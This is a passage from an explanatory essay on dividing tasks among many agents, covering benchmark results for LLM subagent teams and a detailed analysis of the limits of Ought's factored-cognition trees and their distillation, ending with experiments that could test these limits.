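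The limit therefore rewards an even division of work but neither rewards nor penalises pointless subagents. A hundred subagents that take 20 steps each use 2,000 steps in total but add only 20 critical steps. Someone who pays by the token needs a separate limit on the total. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage groups of agents, allows for this with a budget that can include steps, the number of agents, waiting time and money.

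Moonshot's own tests also had fixed step limits. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100. If the orchestrator started a group of subagents at every step, and at least one in each group used all 100 steps, the longest chain would be 15 × 101 = 1,515 steps. The total could be many times larger, depending on the size of the groups. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. If those steps cover all the agents, 100 subagents would average only 15 steps each.

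#### Waiting for the whole group

The formula assumes that nothing in the next stage can start until the whole group has finished. Waiting for the whole group can make a run longer than its critical path. Suppose subagent A takes 10 steps and B takes 40. Task C needs A's answer and takes 30 steps, while task D needs B's answer and takes 10. With one orchestrator step before each group, the run takes 1 + 40 + 1 + 30 = 72 steps. If the orchestrator could start C as soon as A finished and D as soon as B finished, the run would take 1 + 40 + 1 + 10 = 52 steps.

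*AutoSwarm* (2026) presents a framework for teams of agents that schedules work in roughly this way, running independent parts at the same time and letting dependent work start once the system accepts the result it needs. Checking results first can catch a mistake before other agents build on it, although the check takes time. AutoSwarm completed more tasks than single agents and existing multi-agent frameworks. It also changes how the team forms, so the scheduling may not explain the whole gain.

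#### Speed and accuracy

In Moonshot's tests on WideSearch, which involves collecting facts from many sources, a group of agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent. The speedup was smallest for a target score of 30% and largest for 70%. This fits the greedy scheduling bound, which implies that extra workers help most when the total work is much larger than the critical path.

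Accuracy also improved, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp. But a single agent reached 74.9% on BrowseComp when the system cleared the agent's history whenever its context became too full, so about four-fifths of the BrowseComp gain was possible without subagents. Recursive language models showed a similar pattern on some tasks. On Moonshot's internal test, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot had designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

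### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of dividing work from the effect of doing more of it. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system simply joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
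- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets agents exchange messages directly.

The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, and six sets of tasks. One model had been retired and could not be run on the last two sets, which leaves 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The tools and prompts were the same throughout.

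#### How closely the budgets matched

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total iteration limit as the single agent, so each team member got fewer iterations. They also report matching the number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt.

Other figures in the study suggest that token use was not fully matched. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent team 11.4, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If token use had been equal, successes per 1,000 tokens would be proportional to success rates. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and centralised teams only 21.5, which implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the limit covered the agents' reasoning but not their messages.

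The extra tokens make the teams' losses more convincing, because they did worse despite having more to spend. They make the gains less convincing.

#### Which tasks benefited

These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | about 55 | 63.1 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | about 56 | 62.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | about 21 | 31.9 |
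| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks (66.4) and web research (34.7). The only large gain was in financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the effect on the business.

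The Minecraft tasks consist of short chains of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were redundant, because looking up the recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Kim and colleagues rated the financial and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, so complexity alone is a poor guide to whether a team will help. It matters more whether the parts depend on one another.

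Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They fitted an equation to all 260 results, in which the effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236p

where p is the single agent's score on a standardised scale. This reaches zero at p = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%. The rule agreed with 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in the two software-related sets. But the estimate of 0.040 is so uncertain that the true value could be negative, which would lower the threshold. The estimate of 0.236 is also less secure once the analysis allows for there being only six sets of tasks. The small gain on office tasks, where a single agent already scored 62.9%, is an exception. The threshold is a good reason to try one agent first, but it is too rough to use as a cut-off.

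#### Larger teams and stronger subagents

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, which had no agent to catch mistakes, and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work that failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, with independent teams failing on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%.

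A separate test used up to nine agents. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively weak model, did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little from having more than five. The total number of turns tends to grow faster than the number of agents, and a formula fitted to the smaller teams predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. This growth applies less to isolated subagents, which don't exchange messages, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's use of more than ten subagents for complex research.

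They also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams for web research. For all three companies' models, strong subagents with a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse. Anthropic's research system used the stronger model as the lead, with Opus 4 directing Sonnet 4 subagents, though those two are much closer in ability than the pairs in this test. Strong subagents also cost more when the subagents do most of the work, as in a wide search.

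## Which questions a finite human tree can answer

Extra agents improved results in financial analysis and worsened them in Minecraft, so the value of a team depends heavily on the task. The same is probably true of people. In its May 2018 talk, Ought asked whether many short-term workers could match one person working for a long time on "essentially all important tasks", and whether a large enough tree could then do better. On its project page, Ought also asks which tasks, if any, it should expect to stay out of reach.

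To answer a question, a finite tree has to meet four requirements. Workers must be able to explain the pieces to one another in the time they have. The longest chain of dependent steps must finish before the answer is due. Mistakes must be rare enough, or harmless enough, that the final answer is still correct. And the tree must not need more labour than is available. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named.

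### Communication

Suppose each worker has 15 minutes. She needs 3 minutes to read her question and 3 more for each subquestion, which covers writing it and reading the answer. She can then ask at most four:

3 + 4 × 3 = 15

With a depth limit of 5, the full tree has 1,365 workspaces and takes about 341 hours of labour. The 1,024 workers on the lowest level ask no sub-questions, so each has 12 minutes to work on the problem itself. That adds up to about 205 hours, or 60% of the total. Workers spend the rest reading and writing messages.

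If a question takes 6 minutes to read, a worker has time for only three subquestions. The tree shrinks to 364 workspaces, and the 243 workers at the bottom have 9 minutes each, or about 36 hours in total. Doubling the reading time removes more than four-fifths of the useful work because the loss recurs at every level.

The time limit also restricts what reaches the root. At 200 words a minute, the 1,024 workers at the bottom can read about 2.5 million words, or a shelf of long novels. If the root worker spends one minute on each of her four answers, she reads 800 words. That is plenty for finding out which novel mentions a lighthouse first, but very little for judging whether the novels share a sense of humour. A pointer lets her pass on a longer answer, but she still doesn't have time to read it.

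Information has to travel down the tree as well. Suppose a company is designing a sensor, and one worker receives the question "Which laser is accurate enough and costs less than $200?" She correctly replies that there isn't one. Someone who knew the whole project might see that better software could make up for a less accurate laser. But she doesn't know about the software, and the person working on it doesn't know about the problem with the laser, so they will miss this solution unless someone above them thinks to ask whether the software could compensate.

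### Waiting

If everyone asks all four subquestions at once and 1,024 people are available, the tree of 1,365 workspaces takes at most 90 minutes, 15 for each of its six levels. If the same 1,365 workspaces run one after another, as in the relay, they take 341 hours.

Some seemingly unavoidable chains of steps can be shortened. A person who adds 1,000 numbers with a running total needs 999 additions in a row. A group can add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the sums in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds.

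*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many other problems have no such shortcut. It calls a problem inherently serial if later steps depend on earlier ones in a way that no one can bypass without losing correctness. Its proposed examples include mathematical question answering, sequential decisions, and cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at each step, based on their neighbours' states. Many people can update different cells at the same time, but they need the current row before they can start on the next. If each row takes 15 minutes and there is no shortcut, 1,000 rows take 250 hours, however many people help.

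The claim is a hypothesis about the hardest cases of each problem. Particular cases can be easy. For example, if the rule only moves the pattern one cell to the right, anyone can predict row 1,000 by moving the pattern 1,000 cells. Parallel work may also give an approximate answer that is good enough.

A long chain can still reach an answer if nobody is in a hurry, but the rereading that slowed the relay adds up. At 3 minutes per link, it adds 50 hours over 1,000 links.

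### Reliability

In its taxonomy, Ought points out that a mistake by the root worker makes the whole answer wrong, and that a mistake further down can do so too if the people who use it aren't careful. If any mistake ruins the answer, the chances multiply, as they did for the steps of an argument about a film review. For S workspaces that are each right with probability p, independently of the others,

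chance of a correct answer = p^S

With p = 0.99, all 13 workspaces in the flat tree succeed 88% of the time. For 1,000 workspaces, the chance that all succeed is about 1 in 23,000.

One remedy is to give each workspace to three people and take the majority answer. A workspace is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.9997

and 1,000 workspaces all succeed 74% of the time. The cost is three times the labour. It matters that the vote takes place in each workspace. Running the whole tree three times and comparing the final answers would be almost useless, because all three would almost certainly be wrong.

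*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a more economical vote for language models. The system keeps asking for answers until one is ahead of its rival by k votes. This is the same problem as a gambler who plays until she is k coins up or k coins down, so a standard formula gives the chance that the right answer wins:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This version assumes that all wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. With p = 0.99, the rules compare as follows:

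| Rule | Average votes per workspace | 13 workspaces all right | 1,000 workspaces all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1 | 88% | 0.004% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 99.6% | 74% |
| First to lead by two | 2.04 | 99.9% | 90% |
| First to lead by three | 3.06 | More than 99.9% | 99.9% |

Collecting votes until one answer leads by two takes fewer votes on average than a majority of three, and it is more reliable. Most workspaces need only two votes, because the first two people agree. When they disagree, a majority vote lets one more person decide, which causes two-thirds of its errors, while the lead-by-two rule requires at least two more votes.

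The same formula shows that with an error rate of 1% per step, a lead of four votes is enough for a 99% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that practical values of k still work as the error rate for a single step approaches one in ten. However, the calculation assumes that somebody has already divided the task into steps. It also favours very short pieces, which give human workers more to read. A worker who carries out 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, gets them all right only 60% of the time, so the right answer has a much smaller lead over the wrong ones.

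#### Where independence fails

Votes help only if people make different mistakes. If only 40% of workers notice a trap in a question, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and larger votes are right even less often. An average error rate of 1% might mean that people slip occasionally in all 1,000 workspaces, or that everyone fails in the same ten, in which case voting doesn't help.

Shared mistakes can also make a tree without votes more reliable than the formula predicts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the instructions mislead everybody, and workers otherwise make no mistakes. Each workspace is still right 99% of the time, and so is the whole tree.

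The error rate may also depend on the size of the problem. EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested a language model on nested arithmetic and found that mistakes became more common as the nesting got deeper. Deeper nesting meant more steps that all had to be right, but the group also suspected that individual steps had become too complex for the model. In a human tree, a question that has been reworded through five levels may be harder to understand than one straight from the root.

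Voting also requires answers that can be compared. If three workers give three different good reasons why a character left home, no reason has a majority. Someone has to judge whether the answers agree, and that person can also be wrong.

Many mistakes are harmless. If a family wants the cheapest of ten flats, a small error in the price of the most expensive one doesn't change the answer. A tree can be much larger for a question like this than for a proof, in which one false step may invalidate everything after it.

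### Growth

Automating 90% of the actions, Ought's example of a saving that is still too small, lets the same human labour support a tree ten times as large. In a binary tree, with two subquestions per workspace, the number of extra levels is

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3

If a program takes over 99% of the actions, the gain is 6.6 levels, and 99.9% gives about 10.

The argument assumes that the program handles the same share of the work at every depth. If subquestions repeat, memoization can do far better. Suppose workers try to find the meaning of a 20-word sentence by splitting it into two phrases, then splitting each phrase in two until they reach single words. There are about 1.8 billion ways to do this, but the sentence contains only 210 unbroken phrases. If a phrase's meaning doesn't depend on the words around it, workers need to work out how to combine its parts only once. But the meaning often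 does depend on those words, and many hard questions never produce the same subquestion twice.

Ought therefore looked to distillation, which replaces whole subtrees with a trained model. In the talk's version, a person first answers questions with the help of two other people, and a model learns to reproduce the answers of this three-person tree. In the next round, the person asks the model instead of the two helpers, and a second model learns from the results. Each round adds one level to the tree that the model imitates, but nobody has to run more than three workspaces for one question.

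After 20 rounds of training, the model would stand in for a tree with 20 levels of subquestions. People would need about 524,000 hours to work through the tree's 2.1 million workspaces, and would have to start again for the next question. Training the model takes 50,000 hours if each round needs 10,000 examples and each example takes 15 minutes of human work, and the finished model can answer any number of questions. The saving disappears if later rounds need exponentially more examples. Ought acknowledged this condition but didn't address it in the talk.

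Distillation alone also doesn't improve reliability. A model that faithfully copies a tree copies its mistakes, so after 20 rounds it would be as unreliable as the 2.1 million workspaces it replaces. Voting in every round could prevent this. Suppose the human step is wrong 1% of the time, and three independent attempts vote on each answer before the model learns from it. If the model copies the results perfectly, its error rate settles at about 0.03%, because each vote removes about as many mistakes as the next level adds. But the attempts have to be independent at every level, and a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

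### Why universality does not settle the matter

Since recursion with pointers is computationally universal, it might seem that a tree of workers can solve any problem a computer can. For example, Ought suggests that each worker could carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, a very simple device that can run any program by reading and changing one symbol at a time.

This assumes an unlimited budget. If a step takes a person 10 seconds, a billion steps take about 317 years of nonstop work. Stored responses could remove most of that labour, as they did in Affable, but only after someone has supplied a program to run. According to the talk, when a tree fails, it is because the workers can't produce the right program by combining short tasks, not because they can't run it.

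In principle, the workers could try every possible program. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 binary digits long, a finite number but far too many to test. Somebody would also have to recognise the right one. The guarantee Ought wanted, that some finite amount of computation is always enough, is therefore too weak to be useful on its own, because it would hold even if the tree needed more workers than there are atoms in the universe.

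Universality rules out the explanation that the system fails because its rules forbid some kinds of computation. But people who have 15 minutes each may still be unable to work out what to compute.

### An exercise halfway through a textbook

Ought considered problems especially challenging if people normally solve them by learning new concepts over a long period. Its example is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has solved many simpler exercises and has a feel for which methods are likely to work. The workers in the tree haven't read the book and don't have time to read it.

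An exercise from linear algebra makes the difficulty clearer. Let T be a 7 × 7 grid of real numbers, called a matrix, and let I be the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The exercise is to prove that no power of T² + T + I can be zero. The proof is short:

1. A theorem says that every such matrix of odd size has an eigenvector, an arrow v that T only stretches, shrinks or flips. T multiplies it by some real number λ.
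2. T² + T + I then multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1.
3. That number equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, so it is at least ¾.
4. Applying T² + T + I repeatedly multiplies v by a positive number each time, so it never turns v into zero.

A worker who knows only school algebra can check step 3 in a few minutes, and another can look up the theorem for step 1, so the tree could check this proof fairly easily. The hard part is thinking to use an eigenvector, which a student learns to do from earlier exercises.

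The tree could search for the idea instead. Suppose the first half of the book contains 200 definitions and theorems, and a worker needs 15 minutes to test whether one of them solves the exercise. Testing them all takes 50 hours. If the proof needs two of them in the right order, there are 40,000 combinations, which take 10,000 hours to test. If it needs three, testing takes two million hours. A student who can narrow each choice to the ten most promising results, which the tree cannot do, has only 1,000 combinations of three left and usually looks at far fewer.

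Ought tentatively proposed writing down the student's knowledge. Workers would turn the relevant passages into large structures of pointers that record exactly what each statement means. Other workers could then ask whether one statement implies another. Ought recognised that this resembled "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the earlier attempt to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules. It thought it could succeed where that attempt had failed because it could accept methods that require exponentially large amounts of work, which distillation would later replace. The textbook case therefore depends on distillation twice, since even the method for finding the proof may be too large for people to run.

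It is also unclear how much of a student's understanding can be passed on in writing. Suppose each small question she works through improves her understanding by 5%. After 100 questions, it is about 130 times what it was. A worker in the tree has time for four larger questions, each of which improves her understanding by 50%, so she finishes with about five times what she started with. A chain of 25 workers could also get through 100 questions. But if each worker recovers only a fifth of the previous worker's understanding from the notes, the chain makes almost no progress. If each recovers half, understanding grows about two and a half times with each worker, and the chain soon overtakes the student. The figures are arbitrary, but they show how much the chain's progress depends on the quality of the notes.

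### The argument from companies and bureaucracies

Critics think ordinary organisations have already tested the idea. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide difficult work into pieces that people can do separately, yet they often do it badly. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows the law. Both may be honest and hard-working, but a business owner who was also a lawyer would probably write a better contract than the two together. A designer and a programmer have the same trouble. On this view, good ways to divide a problem are scarce, and adding workers doesn't make them easier to find.

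The critics accept that some work divides well, as factory work often does. But they claim that an important question usually contains at least one part that nobody knows how to divide, and that one such part can spoil the answer.

Defenders reply that people in a bureaucracy want different things. They compete for promotion, protect their departments and hide their mistakes. In HCH, every worker is a copy of the same person and is trying to help. Much of the economic theory of organisations attributes inefficiency to conflicting interests, so removing those conflicts might remove most of the problem.

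The critics answer that shared goals don't supply missing information. Even friends who trust one another may use prices to settle who should do a chore, because none of them knows how much trouble it would be for the others. Someone who can't tell a real expert from a confident impostor can't solve the problem by asking a third person, unless she can tell whether that person is an expert. Honest workers may still pass the most persuasive answer up the tree instead of the right one. A larger tree produces more wrong answers, and the most convincing of these are the most likely to reach the root.

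An error that persuades one worker is likely to persuade others, which makes majority votes less reliable. The defenders' best response is that HCH can spend nearly all its effort on checking, with several groups working on the same question in different ways and others criticising the results. A company could rarely afford to spend 99% of its payroll on this. The critics doubt that the workers would know which checks to make, and checking for the wrong kind of mistake won't reveal the real one.

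The two sides also disagree about the effect of size. A hundred rounds of distillation with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of about 10³⁰ workspaces. Defenders expect such a tree to use methods that no human organisation could consider, including searches that would be hopeless for a few hundred people. They add that copies of one model can all learn the same detailed working method, so it only has to be designed once, whereas a growing company has to train every new employee. The critics reply that, in their experience, organisations get worse as they grow. Something might change at 10³⁰, but people could say that about any method that fails at a practical size.

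#### What small failures show

The relay's poor results seem to support the critics, but some defenders had expected them. Before anyone had played, one predicted that a hard problem would take the players more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He was more hopeful about easier problems and, later, about 30-minute turns. Ought also deliberately chose hard tasks, because success on them would have been strong evidence for the method.

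If both sides predict that small trees will fail at hard problems, the failures don't show which side is right. They are evidence against the view that 15-minute workers would succeed without practice or automation. The defenders also have no positive result from a modest-sized tree, so their case is mainly theoretical.

### Evidence that could tell the two views apart

The most direct test would measure how accuracy changes as the tree grows. Researchers could give the same 20 textbook exercises to trees of 10, 100 and 1,000 workspaces, with workers who don't know the subject. Accuracy should level off early if the critics are right that extra workers can't find a better way to divide the problem, and keep rising if the defenders are right. At 15 minutes per workspace, the 20 largest trees would take 5,000 hours in total, or about 33 weeks at the pace of Ought's experiments in October 2019.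 Even then, 20 exercises would reveal only a large difference in accuracy.

The experiment would need two comparisons. Giving one person the textbook and 250 hours would show whether the tree can match somebody who has time to learn. Having a thousand people each try the exercise alone for 15 minutes would show whether the tree succeeds only because one of its workers happens to see the answer.

Other variations could show which requirement causes a failure:

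- An expert could write the subquestions and leave the answers to the workers. If the tree then succeeds, the workers can do the pieces but can't find them, as the critics claim.
- The organisers could double the time per worker and halve the number of workspaces. A large improvement would suggest that reading and explaining had used up too much of the original 15 minutes.
- The same group could practise one working method for several months. If its results hardly improve, the defenders can no longer put the failures down to inexperience.
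- Several people could answer each subquestion separately. If they make the same mistakes, more votes won't make a larger tree reliable.

Language models would make large trees affordable, but most models have already learned the material in ordinary textbooks, so a model that solves the linear algebra exercise may have already known the method. Researchers would need a newly invented subject, with its own definitions and a long series of exercises, and would have to keep each worker from seeing more than a small part of it. Even then, success would show only that models can divide this kind of work, because a person with 15 minutes reads far less than a model and might still fail.

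Researchers can't test the claims about distillation with small trees. They would have to train a model over several rounds and test it after each one on questions whose answers they had kept hidden. If the defenders are right, later models will solve problems that the earlier models and the human trainers could not, without needing ever more training examples. If progress stops after two or three rounds, or the mistakes multiply, approximating a tree of 10³⁰ workspaces is not realistic.
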